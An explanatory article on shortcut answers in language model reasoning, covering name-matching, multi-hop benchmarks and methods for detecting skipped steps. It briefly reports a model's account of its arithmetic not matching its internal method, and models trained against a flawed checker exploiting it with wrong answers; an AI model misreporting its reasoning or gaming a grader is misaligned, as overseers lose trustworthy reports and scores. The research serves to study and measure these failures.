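# Shortcut answers in language model reasoning

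## What a shortcut answer is and why a correct answer cannot reveal it

Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers measure how well these models reason mostly by giving them questions with known answers and counting how many they get right. A shortcut answer is a correct answer that a model reaches while skipping an essential part of the reasoning the question's author meant to test. It earns the same mark as a properly reasoned answer, so a model can score much higher than its reasoning ability warrants on a test that allows many shortcuts.

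A program that only compares names will correctly answer "Who founded Hilton Hotels, Conrad Hilton or Ellsworth Statler?" without any facts about who founded anything. The same program fails on "Who composed the Goldberg Variations, Bach or Goldberg?" because it picks Goldberg, the harpsichordist the piece is named after, instead of Bach, who composed it.

Suppose a test has 100 questions like these. The matching name is the right answer in 90 of them and the wrong answer in the other ten. A program that only matches names scores 90% overall and 0% on the ten. A program that ignores names but has learned nine in ten of the facts, spread evenly over the test, gets 81 of the 90 and nine of the ten right, so it also scores 90% overall. To see the difference, someone has to score the two groups of questions separately, and they would have to suspect already that names matter to split the questions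 that way.

*E-BERT* (2019) describes this problem in LAMA, a test of the facts that a language model has memorised. The correct answer was often the best guess from the name. For example, a model could guess that Apple makes the Apple Watch, or that a person with an Italian-sounding name speaks Italian. The paper introduces a reduced version of the test that leaves out many of the questions whose names make the answer easy to guess.

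Recent models still make the Goldberg kind of mistake. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) built 2,925 questions around pairs of similar scientists, each with a description that fits both and one added fact that rules one of them out. In their motivating example, the model must choose between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity. The answer is Fermi, but Einstein and relativity occur together so often in training text that the association can outweigh the "not". Across eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates in the names-only version ran from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many of the errors came from models that got the relevant facts right when asked about them separately, so ignorance alone does not explain them. The errors could be counted because the association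 led to a wrong answer. When the association and the fact agree, the same habit gives a correct answer, and the score does not show that the model relied on it.

### Questions with two steps

Many reasoning tests use questions that need more than one fact. For example, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) uses the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984 and the 1984 Games took place in Los Angeles, so the answer is the United States.

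This is a multi-hop question. Its intended route, meaning the steps that its author wrote it to require, joins two facts, and the second step uses the result of the first. The year 1984 is the bridge entity, the unnamed intermediate answer that links the facts. Each fact also contains a relation, the link that the question asks about, such as "born in" or "founder of". Writing *r₁* for "birth year of" and *r₂* for "host country of the Summer Olympics in", the intended route is

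*r₂*(*r₁*(Johansson)) = *r₂*(1984) = United States.

A model might be asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year a certain American woman was born, which was 1984. The correct answer is the United States, but the model could also get it from her nationality alone, without using the year or the Olympics. Yang and colleagues noticed this and left such questions out of SOCRATES, the dataset they built to measure two-step reasoning without shortcuts. If the question were about the Spanish footballer Fernando Torres, also born in 1984, the correct answer would still be the United States, but a model relying on nationality would answer Spain.

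Often a retriever, a system that ranks documents by how well they match a query, first fetches text for the model to read. For the Johansson question, a good retriever would return her birth date and something about the 1984 Games. A retriever that only matches her name will return film reviews and biographies, and if one of them calls her an American actress, the model has enough information to take the shortcut.

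A model can answer directly or first write out intermediate reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning in language models by Pan, Liang and colleagues, calls unwritten reasoning implicit and written reasoning explicit. Finding 1984 in a chain of thought does not settle which route the model took, because the written steps need not be the ones that produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes how Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the company Anthropic, as it added 36 and 59. Part of the computation worked like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, and left out the lookup table. The model's description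 did not match its method, though the method may be sound arithmetic.

### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a route to the correct answer that skips an essential part of the intended route without a valid substitute. Papers also call the resulting answers false positives, solution hacks or reward shortcuts, and not all of them define the category the same way.

The definition excludes valid substitutes because plenty of good reasoning departs from what the question's author had in mind. Someone who has never read about Conrad Hilton may know that Statler founded a rival chain, which Hilton's company bought in 1954, and so rule Statler out. That reasoning rests on a relevant fact and supports the answer. Similarly, one can work out 98 × 14 by taking 100 × 14 and subtracting 2 × 14, which gives 1,400 − 28 = 1,372. In *SenseMath*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this a shortcut,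 as most people would, but it establishes the result as firmly as long multiplication does, so it falls outside the definition. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) judge a technique by its role in the solution, so trying out candidate roots of an equation is fine where trial is an accepted method and the search covers every possibility.

A shortcut relies on a regularity in the questions, while a lucky guess does not. Tossing a coin on 100 two-option questions gets about 50 right, and a different set the next time. The name-matcher gets the same 90 right every time because names and answers are correlated in that test. The distinction is less clear when a model guesses "the United States" because many questions about countries have that answer. That guess exploits a regularity, and Yang and colleagues count it as a shortcut.

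Recalling a leaked test item is a separate problem, usually called contamination. If the Hilton question and its answer were in a model's training data, the model may reproduce the answer from memory. This also skips the reasoning, so the definition, read strictly, might include it, but the remedy is different. Newly written questions remove contamination but not name matching, since a new question about who founded Ford or Disney contains the same clue.

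A model can get a mark without a correct answer by tampering with the grader or exploiting a flaw in it. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models against a mathematics checker deliberately flawed to accept any number divisible by 5 as well as the right answer. A model that outputs 10 for every problem would score very well on that checker. Zhang and colleagues class this as "shortcut reasoning", along with cases where a model copies a hint. It seems better to treat it separately, because the answer is wrong and a sound checker would reject it. A shortcut answer such as "Conrad Hilton" is correct, so even a sound checker of final answers will accept it.

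### Available and taken

A shortcut is available if it would give the right answer, but a model takes it only if its answer depended on it. For example, "She is American" is available to any model that has learned the basic facts about Johansson, but such a model may still use 1984 to reach its answer.

Research on natural language inference shows how easily people confuse the existence of a shortcut with a model's use of it. In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Several groups found in 2018 that classifiers trained on the hypothesis alone still beat chance. This is a partial-input test, in which a model must answer without a necessary part of the question or its evidence. Accuracy above chance shows that a shortcut is available, but not that a model given the full input uses it.

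Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this directly. They picked examples that a partial-input classifier got right and edited the context so that the correct label changed. Models trained on the full input could use the new context, even when the unchanged part contained a strong cue for the original label. They tested only RoBERTa-base, on two datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets and finds that models trained on full inputs may still rely on the partial cue, depending on the task and the data.

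Models also leave useful quick methods unused. Zhuang and colleagues gave five models arithmetic problems that, like 98 × 14, have an efficient valid method. The models used such methods in fewer than 40% of their responses to four-digit problems under ordinary step-by-step prompting. Explicitly encouraging them to use number sense raised accuracy by up to 15% for the more capable models, so at least some of them had the skill but weren't using it. All five are older models, including GPT-4.1-mini, and the exact rate may well differ for current ones.

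To show that a model took a shortcut, researchers generally have to change something and see whether the answer changes. Zhang and colleagues add "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by the correct answer, before a problem. They count a shortcut if the model is right with the hint and wrong without it. This rule misses a model that could have solved the problem but copied the hint anyway, because that model is right both times.

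### Why correct labels cannot settle the route

For some tasks, no number of correctly labelled questions can expose a shortcut. A simple proof comes from neurosymbolic AI, which draws conclusions by applying logical rules to what a neural network recognises.

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) uses a task in which a system sees two handwritten digits and must output whether their sum is odd or even. The network is meant to read the digits, and a fixed rule then adds them and checks the parity. The network is trained only on the final label, odd or even, and is never told which digits it is looking at.

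Let the digits be 3 and 8. The intended system reads 3 and 8, adds them to get 11, and outputs "odd". Now imagine a system that replaces every odd digit by 1 and every even digit by 0. It reads 1 and 0, adds them to get 1, and outputs "odd". The agreement is no accident of this pair, because for any digits *a* and *b*

(*a* + *b*) mod 2 = ((*a* mod 2) + (*b* mod 2)) mod 2,

where "mod 2" means the remainder after division by 2. The parity system is right on all 100 possible pairs. It cannot distinguish a 3 from a 7, and no further labelled pairs will bring that out. Ask for the sum itself and the failure is obvious: the intended system gives 11 and the parity system gives 1.

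There can be many such systems. Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, counted them for a toy task in which the label is the parity of three bits. Of the eight possible triples, four have an even sum and four have an odd one. A system gets every label right as long as it reads each even triple as some even triple and each odd triple as some odd triple. That leaves four choices for each of the eight triples, or 4⁸ = 65,536 readings, only one of which is intended. The network they trained on this task learned a wrong reading. Requiring the system to also reconstruct its input from the reading cut the number of readings to 4! × 4! = 576, but the network again learned a wrong one. Labels for the bits themselves rule out some wrong readings, but ruling out all of them takes many labels.

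Bortolotti and colleagues also consider systems that learn the rule as well as how to read the digits. Suppose the training pairs include every combination except an even digit followed by an odd one. A system can then learn to subtract the parity of the second digit from the parity of the first. For 3 and 8 it computes 1 − 0 = 1, which is correct. For 8 and 3 it computes 0 − 1 = −1, which is not one of the two labels.

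In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) argue that shortcuts don't matter if one only wants accurate labels that follow the rules, but can cause problems when the same network is used for something else. Their example is a self-driving car that must stop for pedestrians and red lights. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops the car every time it should. But in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, the same network would drive on with people in the road.

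The parallel with language models is imperfect. In the neurosymbolic case, the network's usual fault is misreading the rule's inputs. A language model may read every name in a multi-hop question correctly but skip the link between them. Asked in which city of the Orange Free State the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born, it can pick Bloemfontein because of the words "Orange Free State", without identifying the author as Tolkien. Marconato and colleagues regard the exact connection between these failures as an open question. In both cases, though, two routes that give the same answer to every question in a test get the same score on it.

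### Shortcut learning before language models

The idea is older than today's language models. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped a range of failures under the name shortcut learning. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real use. For example, image classifiers that recognised cows in pastures failed on cows at the beach, because they relied partly on grass to identify a cow. Animals can use shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues retell a colleague's story about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in colour, but could no longer do so once the experimenters controlled for the smell of the paint.

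Their own demonstration is a small network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those images: classifying by shape, by number of white pixels, or by position. New images with the same layout cannot show which rule the network learned, for much the same reason that parity labels cannot distinguish the two digit systems. When the researchers moved the shapes around, the network dropped to random guessing because it had learned to classify by position.

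Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that can be recognized by its failures elsewhere. Name matching is a shortcut because it fails on questions like the Goldberg one. A shortcut answer is a single correct output of such a rule, so "Conrad Hilton" can be one even though the rule has not failed on that question. Geirhos and colleagues also warned that larger datasets do not remove shortcut opportunities, since many come from real relationships in the world. For example, cows mostly stand on grass, and people who found hotel chains often name them after themselves.

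## Finding the answer in supplied text without connecting the facts

Some shortcuts come from the passages that a test supplies with its questions. The best-studied case is HotpotQA, a 2018 dataset of about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote, each from two Wikipedia articles. In the usual version of the test, the model looks for the answer in ten passages. Two supporting passages contain the facts needed to answer the question. The other eight are distractors, which a retriever picked because their wording resembles the question's. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, point out that the workers never saw the distractors. The workers therefore could not check whether someone reading all ten passages would need both supporting passages to find the answer.

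Zhao, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *HOP, UNION, GENERATE*, use a question of this kind: Emily Beecham is best known for her role in a television series, and the model must say on what date its second season premiered. One supporting passage describes Beecham as best known for *Into the Badlands*. The other is about the series and dates the second season's premiere to March 19, 2017. *Into the Badlands* is the bridge entity, and the intended route is

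Beecham → *Into the Badlands* → March 19, 2017.

A model can get the date without following this route by matching words. If only one sentence in the ten passages mentions a second season that premiered, the model can copy the date from that sentence and ignore Beecham.

A model can also match the type of answer. The question asks for a date, so the model looks for dates. The type alone is not enough here, because the series passage also gives dates for the first episode and the renewal for a third season. If that passage gave the only date in the supplied text, the model could find the answer using only the word "date" from the question.

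Finally, the model can use both facts without linking them. It picks the Beecham passage because her name appears there, and the series passage because it mentions a second season. It gives the right date and cites the right evidence, but never checks that both passages refer to the same series.

All of these methods fail if another passage gives the date a different series began its second season. The model then has two dates that fit, and it can tell which is right only by using the link to Beecham.

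### Decoy passages

Jiang and Bansal first read 50 randomly chosen HotpotQA bridge questions, which link facts through an unnamed entity, and found that a reader could skip the first step in 26 of them.

They then wrote a program that adds decoy passages to defeat the shortcut. It copies the supporting passage that contains the answer, then replaces the answer with a similar word and the title with that of an unrelated article. For example, one question concerns the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier once worked as a software engineer. The company is Tata Consultancy Services, in Mumbai. The decoy describes an Indian technology company called "Valencia Street Circuit Limited", headquartered in Delhi. A model that only looks for the word "headquartered" now finds two cities, while one that has identified Warrier's employer can ignore the decoy.

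Jiang and Bansal tested a strong model of the time with four decoys for each passage that contained the answer, keeping the total number of passages the same. Its exact match score, the percentage of answers identical to the correct one, fell from 42.32 to 26.67. In 96.3% of the cases where the decoys turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer included text from a decoy. A model that matches words would be expected to make such errors. But four near-copies of the right passage could also mislead a model that links the facts badly, so shortcuts may not explain the whole drop.

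When the same model also had to learn which sentences supported the answer, its score fell less, from 43.12 to 34.00. Training the original model on examples with decoys raised its score on the decoy test to 37.65. A model could in principle learn to spot decoys by their out-of-place titles, so the researchers also added a genuine passage with the same title for every decoy.

Some questions can be answered from a single passage no matter what decoys are added. One asks who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and a single sentence about *The Babadook* identifies it as her debut and names the producers. A decoy could make a second passage necessary only by contradicting that sentence. Under the definition used here, answering from that sentence isn't a shortcut, because the sentence fully supports the answer. The question is just easier than its author intended. A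 test that counts any correct answer from one passage as a failure to reason would therefore misclassify answers to such questions.

### Models that read one passage at a time

Two other papers from 2019 tested models that read each passage or sentence separately and so cannot combine two of them: *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, by Min, Wallace and colleagues, and *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, by Chen and Durrett. These models still scored well on HotpotQA. Min and colleagues also found that models could answer questions from their first five words. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering* that these words often reveal the type of answer.

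Ho and colleagues counted word-matching shortcuts automatically. Their program takes the five words on either side of the answer and drops common words such as "the". It flags a shortcut if at least two of the remaining words, and at least 65% of them, also occur in the question. The program flagged 151 of 715 bridge questions (21%) in a small subset of HotpotQA. In 2WikiMultihopQA, a larger dataset whose questions come from templates, it flagged 56 of 5,791 (1%).

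The rule is strict enough to miss a question that a word-matching model could easily answer. In the passage about *Into the Badlands*, the words around the answer include "second", "season" and "premiered", which are all in the question. But the next sentence begins with another date and the name of the network, AMC, so only three of the seven remaining words match and the rule misses the question. This strictness may be part of why the program found a smaller share than Jiang and Bansal did by reading.

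A dataset with little word overlap can still have shortcuts. In 2WikiMultihopQA, the answer is often in the first sentence of a passage. When Ho and colleagues added an unrelated sentence to each passage, the exact match score of a model trained only to give answers fell by 13.4%. The drop was 8.9% when they had also trained the model to identify the supporting sentences and the relations between the entities. The extra training made the model less dependent on the answer's position but no better at the separate steps. When the researchers replaced bridge questions with one of the steps needed to answer them, and reversed comparison questions by asking, for example, who was born later instead of first, scores fell by about half with or without the extra training.

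### Splitting the evidence between two inputs

The one-passage models showed that shortcuts were available in HotpotQA. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) devised a test in *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* to estimate how much of an ordinary model's score could come from these shortcuts. It tests for what they call disconnected reasoning, in which a model can get the answer by looking at parts of the evidence separately and combining the results without further reasoning.

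For a question with two supporting passages, the test works as follows:

1. Remove the first supporting passage, ask the question, and record the model's answer and its confidence.
2. Put the first passage back, remove the second, and ask again.
3. Keep whichever answer has the higher confidence.
4. Compare that answer with the correct one.

If *a₁* and *a₂* are the two answers and *s* is the model's confidence, the final answer is

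*a* = the one of {*a₁*, *a₂*} with the larger *s*.

The model never sees both supporting passages at once. A word-matching model still finds March 19, 2017 when the Beecham passage is removed, but it has to guess from the remaining dates when the series passage is removed. As long as it is less confident in that guess, the final answer is the correct date.

For questions with more than two supporting facts, the test tries every way of dividing the facts into two groups. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to divide *n* facts, so three facts give three divisions and four give seven. If any division succeeds, the question counts as answerable without connecting all the facts. The same method can check whether a model identifies the right evidence. The model picks supporting passages from each input, and the test pools its choices.

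Trivedi and colleagues applied this to XLNet, a large language model of the period. They scored answers by F1, a measure of word overlap that gives partial credit, so that "Barack Obama" earns 80% when the expected answer is "President Barack Obama". XLNet scored 71.9 on HotpotQA. For each question, they credited shortcuts with the lower of XLNet's ordinary score and its split-evidence score, so that shortcuts got no credit for questions the model had originally got wrong. By this estimate, only 17.5 of the 71.9 points required connecting the facts. A much simpler and older model earned roughly as many points by connecting the facts, so most of XLNet's apparent improvement over it came from answering better without connecting them.

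They also checked the test on a version of XLNet that could read only one passage at a time. This model scored nearly the same with the evidence split as with all of it available, which is the expected result if the test works.

The remaining 54.4 points are an upper estimate of XLNet's use of shortcuts, since the test detects available shortcuts whether or not the model took them. Trivedi and colleagues note that the test is also unfair to a model that has already learned one of the facts. If a model has learned from its training data that Beecham starred in *Into the Badlands*, it can connect the facts as intended even when her passage is missing. Current models have memorised far more than XLNet had, so this objection is much stronger now than in 2020.

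The same paper proposes a repair that presents each question with three sets of passages, one containing all the evidence and two missing a supporting passage. The model must say whether each set is sufficient, and it gets no credit for its answer unless it judges all three correctly. A model that ignores Beecham will tend to judge a set sufficient even when her passage is missing. Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet specifically to answer from evidence split across passages, and it scored 59.8 on the original HotpotQA but 40.7 on the repaired version.

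The repair also works together with decoys. On a stricter measure that required the supporting sentences as well as the answer, XLNet trained this way scored 47 with Jiang and Bansal's decoys, 36 with the sufficiency test and 33 with both.

### Building questions that need every step

A different approach is to build the questions so that skipping a step doesn't pay. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, start from a simple calculation. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p* when it has the answer to the previous step, and with probability *r* when it does not. If the steps are independent, a model that works through all *k* steps succeeds with probability *pᵏ*. A model that jumps to the last step succeeds with probability *r*, however long the question is. To reward reasoning, a question therefore needs

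*r* < *pᵏ*.

If *p* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.7, reasoning succeeds on 81% of two-step questions and skipping on 70%, so reasoning is the better strategy. On four-step questions, reasoning succeeds only about 66% of the time, so skipping is better. Adding steps can therefore make a test worse at rewarding multi-step reasoning, unless the test writer also makes the last step hard to answer without the earlier ones.

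MuSiQue builds its questions by combining single-step questions from existing datasets. It uses pairs in which the second question names the answer to the first. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" combine into "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"

Before accepting a pair, they hid the name in the second question and had trained models answer it from a set of passages. If the models usually succeeded, they discarded the pair because the first step was unnecessary. The Beecham question would probably fail this check. With the title hidden, its second step asks when the second season of some series premiered, and ten passages may contain only one such date. The filter rejected almost three quarters of the second-step questions. A similar filter removed first-step questions that models could answer without any passage.

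The researchers also gave each question 20 passages instead of ten, and drew the distractors from passages that answered other questions in their pool. They left the bridge entities' names out of the search so that the distractors would fit the last step without pointing to the right entity. Researchers can control distractors this way only when they supply the text, because on the open web a model can find passages that nobody chose. They also kept questions, answers and passages from the training set out of the test set. Crowd workers turned the results into about 25,000 questions with two to four steps.

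Trivedi and colleagues then trained deliberately limited models on equal numbers of questions from each dataset. The table compares the models' F1 scores with human scores.

| What the model or person received | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One passage and the question | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| All passages, no question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
| Question, no passages | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
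| Question, with evidence split between two inputs | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |
| Humans, with the question and all passages | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

A model that was not given the question still scored 50.1 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, but almost none on MuSiQue. The one-passage model scored about half as much on MuSiQue as on 2WikiMultihopQA.

The individual precautions account for much of the difference. Without the filter for unnecessary first steps, the one-passage model scored 59.2 on MuSiQue instead of 32.0. When the questions were divided randomly between training and test sets, it scored 85.1, and the model that was not given the question scored 69.5. Much of the apparent multi-step reasoning on a carelessly divided dataset may therefore be memorization of the training set.

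The scores by question length suggest that some skipping remained. A model that broke questions into steps and answered them in turn scored 57.9 on two-step questions, 47.9 on three-step and 28.1 on four-step. A model that answered in one go scored around 42 at every length. The inequality predicts similar scores across lengths for a model that jumps to the last step, though other differences between short and long questions could also produce this pattern.

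A harder version of MuSiQue pairs every question with a twin that has the same wording but passages that lack a needed fact. A model gets credit only if it recognises which twin is answerable. The one-passage model's test-set score fell from 35.7 on the original to 2.3 on the harder version, where the best ordinary model scored 34.8. Reading one passage therefore earned almost no credit once the twins were added, while models that could use several passages still earned some.

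### Newer models on the same questions

Most of these studies used models that needed training on each dataset. *MoreHopQA*, by Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues (2024), tested large language models on the same material. Each of its 1,118 questions adds a final step to a two-step question from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA or MuSiQue. For example, "What is the date of birth of the father of Louis XIV?" becomes a question about the date three weeks later. The passages give the father's birthday, September 27, 1601, but not October 18, so the model can't copy the answer from them.

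To look for shortcuts, Schnitzler and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, the supporting passages and only the first two words of each question. It matched the correct answer exactly on 7.4% of the original questions and 1.9% of the extended ones. With the whole question and comparable instructions, it scored 65.0% and 20.8%. Few of these questions, then, can be answered from the passages and two words alone. But the test covers only a narrow kind of shortcut. The Beecham question begins with "Emily Beecham", which doesn't reveal that the answer is a date, while a model that sees the whole question can still match the phrase "second season" in the passages.

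Adding a calculation to a question tests an additional skill and prevents the model from copying the answer, but it doesn't force the model to link the earlier facts. If the model can find the king's birthday without working out who his father was, it can also add three weeks to that date.

The researchers also asked GPT-4 each step as a separate question. On 28.7% of a 150-question sample, it answered the two-step question correctly but missed at least one of the steps, a pattern they label "shortcut reasoning". The rate for Llama 3 70B was 19.3%. Some of the steps counted as missed were probably answered correctly in different words. On the first-step questions, GPT-4 scored 72.7% on exact match but 84.0% on F1, so some answers marked wrong partly matched the expected ones. A model can also handle a step correctly within the two-step question but get it wrong when asked about it separately.

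Reasoning models allow a more direct check because they write a long chain of thought before answering. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) had people label the steps in 1,080 responses from six such models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They counted one step, or hop, for each separate passage the model drew on, and compared the total with the number the question required. They also marked whether each hop was correct and whether any irrelevant hops came before or after the necessary ones.

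The most persistent fault was taking too many hops. On MuSiQue's four-step questions, 45% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's responses brought in irrelevant material before finishing the necessary steps. Chains with missing hops rarely led to correct answers, but on questions comparing two things, Claude sometimes skipped a hop and was still right. For example, a model asked whether Theodor Haecker or Harry Vaughan Watkins lived longer still has an even chance of being right if it looks up only one of them.

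Yadav and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1 had very high accuracy on MuSiQue, but a substantially lower share of its reasoning chains were fully correct. That gap alone doesn't show that the model used shortcuts, because a chain can contain every necessary step and still not count as fully correct if it ends with an irrelevant one.

These results suggest that reasoning models seldom get the right answer while leaving a step out of their written reasoning. They are weaker evidence about how the models find their answers, since a model could find the answer by matching the phrase "second season" and still write out both hops. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so current models may have different error rates.

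Repeating the exercise on newer models would take a lot of human labour, since annotators need about four minutes for each MuSiQue response. Yadav and colleagues tried using GPT-4.1-mini in place of the annotators. Its agreement with them reached 92.6% on one model's responses to 2WikiMultihopQA, but ranged from 46.6% to 78.3% on MuSiQue, which was designed to resist shortcuts.

### What the repairs leave open

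Models can still use the type of answer as a clue, and Ho and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no existing dataset could prevent this. MuSiQue's filter should catch many of the worst cases, because it discards a question if its last step has only one plausible answer in the passages. But the filter removes only the clues that its own models could exploit. Trivedi and colleagues reran it on the finished validation questions, using models trained on MuSiQue itself, and found that it would have rejected another 21% of the last-step questions. A stronger model might find clues in some of the questions that passed.

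Filtering can also let through questions that are difficult because the text lacks a necessary fact. Schnitzler and colleagues found a MuSiQue question that asks for the spouse of the author of *Queen of the Elephants*. One supporting passage names the author as Mark Shand. The other describes the actress Clio Goldsmith, the expected answer, without mentioning Shand or a marriage. A model could still choose Goldsmith because she seems the likeliest person in the passages, or because it remembers the marriage from its training data. Rewriting the passages may prevent the guess, but it cannot remove what the model remembers.

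## Guessing facts from names and from words seen together in training

When a question comes without passages, a model has to answer from what it learned in pretraining, when it learned to predict words in a very large body of text. It may have learned the relevant fact, or only that certain words tend to appear together, which is often enough to give the right answer.

### Names that give the answer away

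LAMA, the test of memorised facts described earlier, consists of sentences with a missing word, such as "The native language of Jean Marais is ___." A model can correctly fill in "French" without knowing who Marais was, because Jean is a common French name. *E-BERT* lists the answers that BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, gave for five French-speaking actors. BERT answered French for Marais, Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane. All five answers look like guesses from the name, and only the one for Marais is right.

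The researchers used two filters to remove questions that a model could answer this way. One, a string-match filter, drops a question if the answer is part of the name, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by ___." It removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.

A person-name filter removes questions with less obvious clues. For the Marais question, BERT completes the prompt "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", then the same prompt with "Marais". If French is among its top three answers for either name, the filter drops the question. The researchers applied the filter only to questions about people's languages, nationalities, and places of birth and death. It removed 58% of the questions about native language and 56% of those about nationality. They called the remaining set LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names".

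The table shows how often a model's first choice was correct, averaged over the relations. The right-hand column is for a version of BERT that received a vector, or list of numbers, in place of each name. The vectors came from the text and links of Wikipedia, so they gave this version information about the person or thing but not the spelling of the name.

| Questions | BERT | BERT with vectors in place of names |
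|---|---|---|
| All | 29.2% | 29.1% |
| After the string-match filter | 22.3% | 29.2% |
| After both filters | 20.2% | 28.2% |

After filtering, BERT lost nine points, almost a third of its score, while the version that could not see the names lost only one. The remaining questions were therefore not much harder for a model that had to rely on other information, which suggests that the filters did not just happen to remove the easier facts. On the full test the two versions looked equally good, although BERT depended far more on names.

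The person-name filter uses BERT's associations, so it removes the answers that BERT would guess. A newer model recognises many more names and could probably guess some of the answers that the filter left in.

### Direct links and popular answers

Two-step questions allow shortcuts that involve no clue in the spelling. Let *e₁* be the head entity, meaning the person or thing that the question names, *e₂* the bridge entity and *e₃* the answer. The intended route is then

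*e₂* = *r₁*(*e₁*), *e₃* = *r₂*(*e₂*).

For example, in the question "Which country is Twitter's CEO a citizen of?", the head entity is Twitter, the bridge entity is the CEO, and the answer is the United States.

A subject-object shortcut goes directly from *e₁* to *e₃* because the two often appear together in training text. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, counted 35,435 co-occurrences of "Twitter" and "United States of America" in Wikipedia. A model that has learned this association can answer without knowing who Twitter's CEO is. They found no co-occurrences of Nick Rimando and London, which another question connects through the goalkeeper's position, his sport and the country where the sport began. For more than two thirds of 3,000 questions with two to four steps, the head entity and the answer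 appeared together at least once.

A model using a relation-object shortcut ignores the head entity and picks a popular answer that fits the wording. The United States has hosted more Summer Olympics than any other country, so it is the best guess for who hosted the Games in an unnamed year.

The two shortcuts need different checks. Researchers can detect a popular answer by removing part of the question and seeing whether the model still gives it. This test does not detect a direct link between Twitter and the United States, because the name "Twitter" alone triggers the link and has to stay in the question. Finding such links requires searching the model's training text.

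### SOCRATES

Yang and colleagues combined both checks in SOCRATES, which tests latent (unwritten) two-step reasoning. Most developers do not publish their training data, so the researchers used a proxy corpus of 4.8 billion documents. They dropped every question whose head entity and answer appeared together in any of these documents. The Johansson question would fail this filter because many pages mention both her and the United States.

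To check whether a model was just guessing a popular answer, the researchers gave each model ablated prompts, which leave out part of the question. If the model still produced the right answer, they treated it as a guess and left the question out of that model's score. They also asked each model for the two facts separately, because a model cannot be expected to use a birth year it has never learned.

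The resulting measure is latent composability. Among the questions that a model cannot guess, it is

latent composability = (number with both facts and the two-step answer right) / (number with both facts right).

Suppose a model knows both facts behind each of 500 two-step questions and answers 160 of them correctly, or 32%. If the ablated prompts show that 100 of those 160 were guessable, removing them leaves 400 questions, 60 of which the model answered correctly. Its latent composability is 15%, less than half the original figure.

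Yang and colleagues tested 41 models and found that latent composability was about a third as high on SOCRATES as on data that allowed shortcuts. They also found that 85.3% of the queries in an earlier dataset of two-step questions were prone to shortcuts.

The results also depended heavily on the kind of bridge entity. The best models reached over 80% when the bridge was a country but only about 6% when it was a year. Across the whole dataset, GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, scored 7.6% when it had to answer immediately and 92.8% when it could write a chain of thought. It therefore knew the facts but could rarely combine them without writing out the step in between.

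The corpus filter may have missed some direct links, because a model may have learned from documents that are not among the 4.8 billion. It must also have discarded some questions that models would have answered by combining the facts, because co-occurrence doesn't prove that a model would have used the link. The remaining questions join things that people seldom write about together, and models may find such questions unusually hard for other reasons. The study covers only two-step questions and models from 2024 or earlier.

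### Newer models

Later models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) combined unrelated facts to avoid direct links between them. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. That number is 37, and the 1937 winner was Roger Martin du Gard. Few documents are likely to mention both Martin du Gard and rubidium. Greenblatt also chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%.

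Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-step questions and 34% of the three-step questions without written reasoning. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did much better than chance on the four-step questions.

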